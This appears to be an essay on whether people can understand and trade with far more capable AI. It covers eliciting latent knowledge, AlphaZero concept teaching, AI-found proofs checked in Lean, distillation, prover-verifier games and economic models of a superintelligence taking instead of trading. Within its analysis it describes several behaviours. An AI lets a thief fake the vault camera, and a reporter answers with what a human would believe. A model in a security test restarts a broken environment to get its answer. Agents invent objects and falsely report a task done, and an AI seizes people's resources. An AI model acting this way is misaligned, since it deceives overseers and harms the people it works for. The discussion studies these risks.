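Even when both sides have a concept, someone has to find the right translation. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that guards a diamond by operating a vault whose machinery is too complicated for the owner to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if a given plan is carried out. The system searches for plans whose forecast looks good to the owner, with the diamond still in its place.

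Some plans produce that picture by putting a screen in front of the camera while a thief takes the diamond. The predictor must somehow represent the screen to forecast the picture correctly. The owner therefore trains a second program, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" She can train the reporter only on cases where she knows the answer.

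She hopes to get a direct translator, which finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and puts it into her terms. But she might instead get a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
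| A clumsy thief takes it | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A skilled thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

The owner can label the first two cases correctly, and both reporters get them right. If the training data included a case like the third, she would label it "Yes", and training would favor the human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues looked for training data that would separate a reporter that answers truthfully from one that imitates a human observer. One person could secretly tamper with the camera and label the result herself, so a reporter imitating an ordinary observer would get it wrong. But training might then produce a reporter that imitates a very careful observer, who checks for every trick people can think of. This reporter would label the tampered examples correctly but still miss a trick that relies on physics nobody knows. AI assistants could try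 to teach people the physics, but that might take far more computing than training the predictor did.

Another idea is to prefer the simpler reporter. A human simulator has to contain a model of how a person thinks, which may be large but doesn't grow with the predictor. A direct translator may have to grow, because if the predictor models the world as atoms, the translator has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond in a room. So a preference for simplicity may favor the wrong reporter when the gap between the two world models is widest. Preferring the faster reporter looked more promising, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but Christiano and colleagues found possible failures there too.

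If "the diamond is in the room" is a natural latent and the theorem's other conditions hold, a correct translation exists, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. That year Burns, Ye and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, searched inside language models for a signal that behaves as truth should, giving a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. Reading this signal gave slightly more accurate answers than asking the models directly. But Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, showed that other signals can pass the same test, including one for what a character mentioned in the prompt believes. Finding that signal is much like finding the human simulator instead of the translator.

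In a third, more encouraging experiment, Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt (*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, 2023). They trained simple reporters on easier questions without Bob, and the best reporters still recovered most of the models' knowledge on harder questions with Bob. So a direct translator may be easier to find in practice than in the worst case. But the researchers in all three studies knew the right answers, so the results don't show how a reporter would handle facts that no person can check.

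### Does fluency solve the problem?

Today's language models discuss diamonds, thieves and faked pictures as easily as people do, so they may seem to have already solved the problem. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes a similar view, that any agent that learns a human language thereby learns its concepts.

Fluency is good evidence that a model has some counterpart of our everyday concepts. Wentworth's essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes the alternative, in which human concepts can't be translated faithfully into an AI system's terms. Almost no technical approach to alignment would then work, because instructions would lose their meaning. He gives a roughly 10–20% chance that AI will be approximately that alien.

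A fluent system can still fail the vault test. Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure only if the system understood the question. The human simulator does understand it, because it uses what people mean by "diamond" to predict what the owner will believe. Language models learn largely by predicting what people write, so they too could be answering with what a person would say rather than what they have worked out.

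In ordinary conversation, the two usually agree. A model that corrects a popular mistake isn't imitating the average person, but it may be imitating an expert. To tell whether it is, we would need questions that the model can answer correctly but the best experts would get wrong, and nobody can write the answer key for those in advance.

Fluency may also be more misleading for some concepts than others. A reply to Wentworth's essay predicts that an AI system could well have a concept of electrons like ours but might have nothing that matches "easy to understand", because what is easy depends on the thinker as well as the world. A system that never makes an effort might instead sort problems by which methods work on them. The reply also includes human values among the concepts such a system might lack. Another reader objects that any system good at predicting people will need to represent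 their values. But the system could represent them merely as facts about people, as a biologist can know what attracts an ant without wanting it herself.

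## How well do today's stronger models teach people and weaker models?

Whether people could learn the concepts of a much more capable agent can't be settled without evidence, and some already exists. AI models beat people at chess and prove theorems that people had failed to prove for generations, and large models outperform small ones at most tasks. In each case, researchers can try to teach the people or the smaller models and measure what they learn.

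### Four grandmasters learn from AlphaZero

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, even though AlphaZero learned without any human games. But a chess program's strength may not come from those concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded ideas such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

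Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They treated a concept as a pattern of activity in AlphaZero's network. When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible continuations and picks one, and each position along the way sets the network's units to certain levels. The researchers searched for a list of weights v, one for each unit, that gives a higher total along the chosen continuation than along a rejected one:

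v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the units' levels at the same depth in the chosen and rejected continuations. Suppose a network had three units, with levels of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 in the chosen continuation and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6 in the rejected one. A weight on the first unit alone would separate the two continuations. The real layers had up to 16,384 units, so many lists of weights would work, and the researchers favored those with the smallest total weight, which leave most units out. For plans that succeed by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

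To find positions that involve advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 rating points, enough for the stronger one to score about 61% against the weaker. They kept the positions where the two versions disagreed about the best move.

Two filters then removed nearly all the candidate concepts. The first tested whether a weaker player could learn a concept from examples. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the test positions. The researchers trained it on the final version's moves in some positions that illustrated the concept, then tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

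The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept from the patterns that appear in the network when it processes grandmasters' games, and again from the patterns that appear when it processes AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. So of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

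Because of the filter, the grandmasters saw only concepts that a weaker player had already managed to learn. The 97.6% figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people, since some of the rejected candidates were probably familiar ideas and others may have applied to only one position.

All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

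| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for that average, but eight rises and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still unlikely to be pure luck, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

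It is harder to say what the grandmasters learned. After studying a few dozen of AlphaZero's moves, they may have started to look for stranger moves in general. The researchers addressed this problem for the AI student by comparing training on examples of a concept with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which led to much less improvement. The grandmasters' test had no such comparison. It also counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, and the study didn't test whether the grandmasters went on to win more games. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, which seems right.

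In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the center. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so several moves later White could give up a queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead. Without the pawn move, White would be losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two afterwards, and described the idea in another of the puzzles as useful but "not natural".

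Every part of that plan was familiar, since players do provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens, though rarely like this. Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for this concept have in common, so the grandmaster seems to have learned from examples something that neither side could put into words.

Learning from a stronger player doesn't necessarily close the gap, either. Carter notes in *The Legibility Problem* that top grandmasters, who constantly study with chess programs, are stronger than any earlier generation. They still can't fully understand many of the programs' moves, and a human partner no longer improves the best programs' play.

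### Proofs that people can check before they understand them

A chess move only has to work, whereas mathematicians also expect a proof to explain why its conclusion is true. AI models produced many proofs in autumn 2026, so in some cases we can now compare how quickly people checked a result with how quickly they understood it.

Much of the checking relies on Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. Early in November, an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how far a quantum computer can outdo an ordinary one at yes-or-no questions about random data. Lean verified the proof. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that human experts had also gone through and understood it.

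A month earlier, OpenAI had released 722 mathematical manuscripts by one of its models. About 45% came with proofs written in Lean, which a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes formal proof. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the Lean proofs and confirming that they were internally consistent, without understanding any of them. The other manuscripts, roughly 400, had no proofs that could be checked this way.

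On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the AI model Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean code. At one line a second for eight hours a day, reading it would take about 590 days.

Checking the proof took a day. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran all of it through Lean and through a second, independently written checker, and neither found an error (Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). A checker confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so someone also has to make sure that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis (Hindustan Times, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*). Rubinstein set out the proof's five main theorems and explained why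 they mean what they should.

Understanding has come more slowly, even for Alpöge. He chose the general approach, but Claude worked out parts of the argument outside his expertise. He warned that his summary of those parts "might make zero sense". The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

Five days after the announcement, a team at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, which would take less than three days to read at the same speed. They also made a version of about 300,000 lines meant to be easier to follow. Both versions prove the same theorems as the original and passed the same kinds of checks. But Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) cautions that even the shorter code differs from an argument written for mathematicians to study.

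Several people are trying to write such an argument. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It then reduces that inequality to 13 simpler hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two longer write-ups, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, that connect the argument step by step to the Lean code. AI did much of the work on these too, and no person has yet fully reviewed them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but leaves one essential estimate unproved.

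So by early December, mathematicians could outline the proof but couldn't yet fill in all the details. According to Root.cz, one central idea is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. As a simple example of such a conflict, no positive whole number below 1,000 is divisible by 1,000. The proof's actual construction is far more complicated.

Two weeks is too short to show that people can't understand a proof, because long proofs take time to understand whoever writes them. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are also still working through a rival 900-page draft, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and shared with colleagues months earlier.

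It also isn't clear that the proofs contain any concept that people lack. In October, OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker result that mathematicians saw as a stepping stone. The mathematician Jonathan Keating, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, said that the proof used many things people "had toyed with" but hadn't had the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. That sounds like AlphaZero's plan with the bishop, a new combination of familiar parts. Keating's first impression was that the November proof worked very differently, but Alpöge expects most of his argument to turn out to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route.

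Opinions differ on how much the delay matters. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share and gain insight from, so the AI-generated ones don't qualify. This is partly a disagreement about what "proof" means. Someone who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true can rely on Lean. But hardly any mathematician doubted that it was true, and many wanted a method they could use elsewhere, for which an unread proof is of little use. Sanderson (2026) proposes in *If math is more than proof* that universities give people who find a compelling explanation the kind of credit they have given for new proofs.

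AI models could write the explanations too, and the guides to the Riemann proof suggest that they already help. But Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, calls their record at exposition decidedly mixed. He expects them to improve considerably, but warns that a proof can be written so slickly that the routine steps and the difficult ones look equally easy. Small stumbles in a human author's account can help a reader see which steps are hard. An author who finds every step easy may not know where a weaker reader will get stuck.

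### When a better teacher makes a worse student

AI developers often use distillation, in which they train a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. From a picture labeled "cat", a student learns only that the picture shows a cat, but if it imitates a teacher that gave "cat" a probability of 90% and "dog" 8%, it also learns something about how similar cats and dogs look.

Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, found that as the teacher model grew, a small student model's accuracy first rose and then fell. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The student has too few parameters to reproduce what a very large teacher does, so it learns better from a simpler model.

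Their remedy was to train a medium-sized assistant on the large model and have the small model learn from the assistant. On a test of sorting pictures into ten categories, a two-layer student scored 70.2% on its own, 72.6% with a ten-layer teacher, and 73.5% with a four-layer assistant in between. A chain of agents doesn't reduce the number of bits a message needs, as we saw earlier, but an assistant can still help here because the difficulty is in what the student can learn.

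*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in language models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. A better teacher helped up to a point, after which further improvement made the student worse. That point depended on the difference in how well the two models could learn, not on size alone, so a small teacher with a lot of training could also be too good for its student. Distillation was worthwhile mainly when a teacher already existed or would have several students, and when the student's training budget was limited. With enough data and computing power, ordinary training did as well or better.

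A similar problem occurs with models that reason step by step. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained models of various sizes on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Models with up to three billion parameters didn't consistently benefit from long chains of reasoning or from solutions by larger teachers, and often did better with shorter solutions or those of a smaller teacher. Training on a mixture worked best. For example, one three-billion-parameter model scored over eight points higher on two sets of competition problems when trained on both long and short solutions than when trained on long ones alone.

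In the chess study, by contrast, the final version of AlphaZero taught a far weaker version very efficiently. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the student played the positions for a concept as well as AlphaZero had after between 10,000 and 250,000 further rounds of training against itself. But the researchers had discarded any concept that the student couldn't learn. A very strong teacher can apparently still teach a weak student if somebody chooses lessons that suit the student.

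Distillation is also a narrow kind of teaching, because the student copies answers and can't ask why a step follows. A person who is lost can ask for a simpler explanation, so the capacity gap is evidence of a problem with imitation more than with explanation.

### Rewarding solutions that a weaker reader can check

Developers can train a strong model to write answers that a weaker reader can follow, instead of choosing among its existing answers. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this with grade-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They borrowed the roles of prover and verifier from interactive proofs.

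A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A much stronger model, the prover, wrote the solutions in one of two roles. It earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier rated convincing when it played the helpful role, and for incorrect ones rated convincing when it played the sneaky role. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, so earlier tricks tended to stop working.

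Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became more accurate. The solutions also became easier for people to judge in limited time, although the training had used only a small model as the reader. Rewarding a strong model for correct answers alone made its solutions harder to judge, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them as before that training.

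The prover that had to convince the verifier wrote clearer solutions, but it gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. It may well be worth accepting for an agent that can't check answers any other way, since a more accurate model is of limited use to someone who can't tell which of its answers are wrong.

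It is hard to know how large this tax would be elsewhere. The people in this study could have solved the problems themselves with more time, but a problem like the Riemann hypothesis may have no argument that a weak reader could check unaided. In that case, rewarding clarity would not produce one.

### Two robots that talk too much

In the cases so far, one side knew more than the other about a shared subject. In real cooperation, each side often sees something the other misses, and they have to combine what they know. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) tested whether language models can do this by talking.

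Two simulated agents, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, had to do chores in a house, such as putting a toy on a shelf. They started in different rooms, and each kept a private map of the rooms, furniture and objects it had seen. Only the humanoid could clean things, fill them or switch them on. The agents worked without messages, with messages that each used up a turn, or with messages that didn't use a turn. In the main test, both ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

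| Messages | Tasks fully completed | Joint decisions where both chose the same action on the same object | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6% | 94.1% | 0 |
| Each costs a turn | 52.9% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| Free | 41.2% | 22.4% | 13.4 |

When the agents could talk, they almost stopped duplicating each other's work, but they completed fewer tasks. When each message used up a turn, success also fell for two other models, by 37 points for one and five for the other. The lost turns can't be the main reason, because agents did even worse when messages didn't use up a turn.

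The problem was the content of the agents' messages. When sending a message used up a turn, the agents mentioned objects 511 times. In 337 of those mentions, neither agent had seen the object, so the speaker was either inventing it or guessing what it would find. Only 59 mentions told the listener about an object that only the speaker had seen. When messages didn't use up a turn, the agents kept repeating almost identical status reports. In one episode, they agreed that they had finished a task they hadn't done.

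Dongre and Hakkani-Tür also measured how far the two agents' world models overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without messages, the agents explored most of the house and ended with an overlap of 0.92. When sending a message used up a turn, each agent explored less, and the overlap in what they had seen was 0.67. Including what they had heard from each other lowered the overlap to 0.51, but would have raised it to 0.86 without the unseen objects. The measure probably exaggerates the harm, because it adds an invented object to the listener's beliefs but not to the speaker's, though this doesn't affect the drop in completed tasks.

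Conversation could also help. One task required the agents to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then move both to the kitchen shelves. They completed a third of it in silence and all of it when they could talk. Current models are much stronger than the ones in this study and may make things up far less. But in the main test, talking wasn't useful overall, even though the agents shared a model, a language and a goal.

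### From these gaps to larger ones

The gap between people and ants is far wider than any of these gaps. AlphaZero and a grandmaster play with the same pieces, the same moves and the same definition of a win. People posed the Riemann hypothesis and designed the formal language in which its proof is written. These successes are therefore stronger evidence that people can learn new combinations of concepts they already have than that they could learn a concept with no counterpart in their world model.

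The grandmasters were also exceptional students, among the top 0.004% of ranked players. A casual player might learn nothing from the same puzzles. If so, it may matter a lot whether a superintelligence would have to teach everyone or only a few specialists whom others trust.

To extrapolate, we would want to know how learning changes as the gap between teacher and student widens. The work on distillation scaling comes closest to measuring this, but its largest model had only about 88 times as many parameters as its smallest. A person has over 300,000 times as many neurons as an ant. Parameters and neurons are different things, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests how far we would have to extrapolate.

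A larger agent might do better than these teachers. AlphaZero did not do the teaching itself. Researchers searched its network, discarded almost everything they found, and picked the puzzles. An agent that understood its students, and had something to gain from being understood, could do that work itself by first testing each lesson on a simulated student.

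## When does the larger agent gain more by trading than by taking?

A larger agent that wants to trade has a reason to make itself understood. People who expect a superintelligence to trade with us often cite the theory of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817 to explain trade between countries. According to the theory, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

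### A cat video for two hamburgers

In *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, Armstrong illustrates the theory with a person and an AI system that can both make hamburgers and cat videos. The person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either one, while the AI needs only 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video.

The AI is better at making both videos and hamburgers, but the gain from trade depends on what each side gives up. To make a video, the person gives up one hamburger, while the AI gives up four. The person therefore has what economists call a comparative advantage in videos. Suppose she trades the AI one video for two hamburgers. She spends 10,000 joules making the video instead of 20,000 making the hamburgers, so she saves 10,000 joules. The AI spends 10 joules making the hamburgers instead of 20 making the video, so it saves 10.

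But the AI could do far better by taking her energy, because it could make 500 videos with the 10,000 joules she uses to make one. Armstrong doesn't count the energy needed to arrange the swap, but it is easy to add.

| What the AI does | AI's gain (joules) | Person's gain (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 0 | 0 |
| Swaps, at no cost to arrange | 10 | 10,000 |
| Swaps, after spending 8 joules on explaining the offer | 2 | 10,000 |
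| Swaps, after spending 15 joules on explaining the offer | −5 | 10,000 |
| Takes the energy she would use for one video | 10,000 | −10,000 |

The AI gains a thousand times as much by taking as by trading. If the explanation takes more than 10 joules, the AI won't make this swap. Better terms would hardly help, because even if she accepted a single hamburger for the video, the AI would save only 15 joules.

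The AI also has to consider the chance that theft fails. Armstrong supposes the person can make 100 videos a day and the world lasts only one day. He says the AI would then try to seize her energy even with a 1 in 50,000 chance of success. That figure assumes the AI loses almost nothing if it fails. Her energy for the day is worth 1,000,000 joules, and a day's trade would save the AI 1,000 joules. If a failed theft ended the trade, the AI would need a better than 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If failure also brought a fine of 1,000,000 joules, the AI would need slightly better than even odds.

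The AI also has less reason to steal if the person can sell her energy as well as her videos. Suppose she offers 10,000 joules for 100 hamburgers. The AI spends 500 joules making them and gains 9,500, compared with 10,000 from theft. If a failed theft would lose it this deal, it should steal only when it is more than 95% sure of success. She gets 100 hamburgers for the energy she used to need to make one. An owner of something valuable can therefore benefit from trading with a much more productive neighbor, provided that theft carries some risk.

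Ricardo's theorem assumes that either side can refuse to trade and securely keep what it has, and that trades cost little to arrange. These conditions hold fairly well between countries, partly for reasons that have nothing to do with comparative advantage. Armstrong points out that much of a country's value is in its people and infrastructure, which are hard for an invader to take over, and that voters and elites may object to a war. Few countries plan far ahead, and hardly any are better than another at everything. He concludes that comparative advantage will make an AI trade with people who already have some guarantee against theft, but won't provide that guarantee.

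### Horses

Even an agent that nobody robs may be unable to support itself by trading. Suppose the person in the example had no energy of her own and had to get it from the AI in exchange for videos. The AI would give at most 20 joules for a video that takes her 10,000 to make. She would still have a comparative advantage in videos, but she couldn't trade for enough energy to make one.

Working horses ended up in much the same position. England had 3.25 million of them in 1901, long after railways had taken over long-distance haulage, but fewer than two million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, says there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but it was "so low that it did not pay for their feed".

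In the United States, a mature farm horse ate the output of about three acres of cropland a year (Olmstead and Rhode 2001, *Reshaping the Landscape*). At the peak in 1915, feed for horses and mules took up 93 million acres, about the area of Montana, not counting the pasture they grazed. Horses and mules ate more than a fifth of the food they helped farmers grow, according to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*.

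Tractors ran on cheaper fuel and didn't need feeding in winter. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, and by 1960 feeding those that remained took only 5 million acres of cropland. Farmers also spent about 760 million fewer hours looking after draft animals in 1944 than in a typical year around 1920.

Tractors took decades to replace horses, partly because early tractors could plow a field but couldn't weed between rows of growing corn. According to Olmstead and Rhode, the first general-purpose tractor that could do this appeared in 1924. Until then horses had a niche, much as Grace expects people to have one for a while after AI becomes very powerful.

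Comparative advantage always applied to horses. It determined which job suited a horse that the farmer kept, but it didn't guarantee that the horse's work was worth the cost of its feed.

Horses also owned nothing. A horse with a secure title to three acres could have fed itself no matter how little its work was worth. Many people own land, houses or shares, and others have a claim on the state, so the value of their work may matter less than whether they can keep what they have. Affection can help too. The United States still had about 5.3 million horses and similar animals in 1999, and people presumably kept most of them for riding and company.

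### A little sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people would keep what they have. He is replying to the claim that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system has plenty of energy elsewhere. If they surrounded the Sun with collectors that captured all its light, they would lose about one part in two billion of their energy by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. The businessman Bernard Arnault could easily afford to give away the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune, about $77, but he doesn't give that much to everyone who would like it.

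People might offer to work in exchange for the sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to getting $77 from Arnault by selling him a cookie. Even if the cookie were worth $77 to Arnault, he could buy one elsewhere for far less. Likewise, a superintelligence would gain from the trade only if people used the sunlight to make something it valued more than what it could make with the same light.

Yudkowsky accepts Ricardo's theorem and gives his own example, in which two countries save labor by trading hot dogs for buns. But he says the arithmetic depends on both parties continuing to exist. When Europeans reached the Americas, the land there could be worth more to them than the labor of the people who lived on it.

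This is a good reply to the claim that abundance alone will protect people. If a superintelligence has no reason to spare us, it won't do so just because it would give up little. But because it would give up so little, even a very weak reason would be enough. Yudkowsky calculates that human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts altogether, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A superintelligence that cared about people even slightly could keep them alive and still have almost all of that sunlight. If it faced a small risk in robbing them, it could trade instead, since people could sell it nearly all of Earth's sunlight and live on the rest.

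Yudkowsky's conclusion also requires at least one superintelligence that always wants more energy. He argues that competition between companies will produce it. If OpenAI built an AI that settled in the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He cites OpenAI's model o1, which in a 2024 security test found that the computer it was supposed to break into hadn't started. It managed to start a new copy and make it output the answer. This is evidence that training on hard problems makes AI persistent at its assigned task, but much weaker evidence that such an AI would want to use up the Sun, which is a different goal from finishing a task.

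### Scarce computing power

Some economists are more hopeful about human work because computing power will always be limited. Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may become better than people at every job. Suppose an hour with an AI doctor is worth $1,000 to a patient, and an hour with a human doctor is worth $200. The same computing power could do engineering worth $2,000. If the AI sees the patient, it gives up $2,000 to produce $1,000. It is better for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient, which together produce $2,200.

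Readers objected that computing will become very cheap. Smith replied that a richer society will also find more valuable uses for it, so using it on a minor job will always mean giving up something better. That is possible, but it depends on how fast the valuable uses multiply. If computing power grows faster than the supply of $2,000 engineering jobs, some of it will be used in clinics.

*Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* objects that comparative advantage implies only that some human work will remain valuable. The principle can't be used to predict how many jobs there will be, what they will pay or who will get most of the gains.

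*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a direct reply to Smith, adds that an AI could often finish a job in less time than it would take to explain it to a person. This is the same problem as the 15-joule explanation, and a large gap in speed would make it worse. The essay also notes that most jobs use up something valuable. Suppose an AI carpenter can get six tables out of a tree and a human carpenter only four. If a table sells for $100, buyers with AI carpenters might bid the price of a tree up to $500. A human carpenter would then turn a $500 tree into $400 worth of tables, so nobody would hire him even if he worked for free.

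Smith largely agrees about shared resources. He thinks horses lost their place because they needed city land and human care, which people could use more profitably in other ways. People could lose their place too if AI companies bid up the price of energy until others couldn't afford food. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he wrote that the danger was AI using up the land and energy people need, and he called for some legal limit on data centers.

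Smith's argument therefore works only if the main limit on AI is something people don't need themselves. Computer chips may be such a limit. He cites Rock's law, an observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while energy prices haven't changed much. That suggests something other than energy makes computing expensive. But if AI learned to build chip factories cheaply, land and energy could become the main limits.

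### Wages when AI can do all work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what people would earn if computers could do every kind of work, including physical work with the help of machines, and total computing power kept growing. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that if the amount of it stays fixed, either the economy eventually stops growing or the price of that work rises without limit. Energy production is a likely example. Other work, such as hospitality or live performance, is supplementary, meaning that the economy can keep growing without more of it. Restrepo proves that computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may be left entirely to people.

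A person who competes with AI then earns

wage = A × c

where c is the amount of computing power needed to replace her, and A is the value of what one unit of it could produce elsewhere. If replacing a nurse for an hour takes three units of computing and each unit could produce $10 worth of something else, she earns $30 an hour. Nobody would pay her more, because AI could do the job for $30. In work that people keep to themselves, the wage is below this limit, since otherwise it would pay to automate the work.

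This is consistent with Ricardo. Trading partners are supposed to specialize, but when one is far bigger than the other, the bigger one makes both goods, and its own costs set the price. If only people did some bottleneck job, their output would stay fixed while everything else grew, and the shortage would make it worth using computers for that job too.

Wages therefore stop growing while output continues to rise, and workers' share of income falls toward zero. Restrepo quotes estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that the world's computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Even at 10¹⁸ operations a second each, eight billion brains would supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total.

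A tiny share of an enormous economy can still be a good income. Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as they were before AI, because otherwise workers could do better by setting up a zone without AI and producing things the old way. Ricardo's theorem also requires this option of being left alone. Some workers could still lose income suddenly. If better software, rather than more computing power, makes automation possible, a group's wages drop as soon as AI can do the last job that only they could do.

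The proof assumes that labor and computing power are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that a zone without AI would also have to compete for land and energy, but replies that AI would help expand the supply of both. He adds that even if it didn't, the total income from wages and land would still rise, and people own the land. His reply is strong for landowners as long as they keep their land, but a worker who owns none may gain little.

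In a *Discussion* of the paper (2025), Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian call the benefit to workers "much less assured". Rare minerals could limit growth even if AI did all the work. The owners of AI might also gain so much political power that employers would no longer have to pay workers what their work was worth.

Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe Restrepo's model as a formal version of the argument that people could trade with ants. Benzell compares the zone without AI to a forest where anyone can cut some wood and make a knife, and objects that a powerful AI might need the wood first. Setting catastrophes aside, he still sees about a 70% chance that average real wages will be higher a century after such AI arrives.

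### Reasons for a thief to hold back

Restrepo assumes competitive markets in which workers are paid and nobody steals. Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, drops that assumption. He models a superintelligence that doesn't care about people and wants the zinc they own. He starts with a government that can punish theft, then weakens people's position step by step.

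| People's position | What the AI does | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish the AI | Buys the zinc | Punishing the AI costs people less than putting up with the theft |
| They can't punish it but can move to a rival AI's territory | Takes only part of the zinc | The AI is patient, and rivals take less and don't collude with it |
| They can't escape, but the AI expects to stay for a long time | Taxes them | The AI is patient, and people produce less after losing everything |
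| The AI has only one chance to take anything | Pays in advance | People produce very little until it pays, and it is willing to wait |

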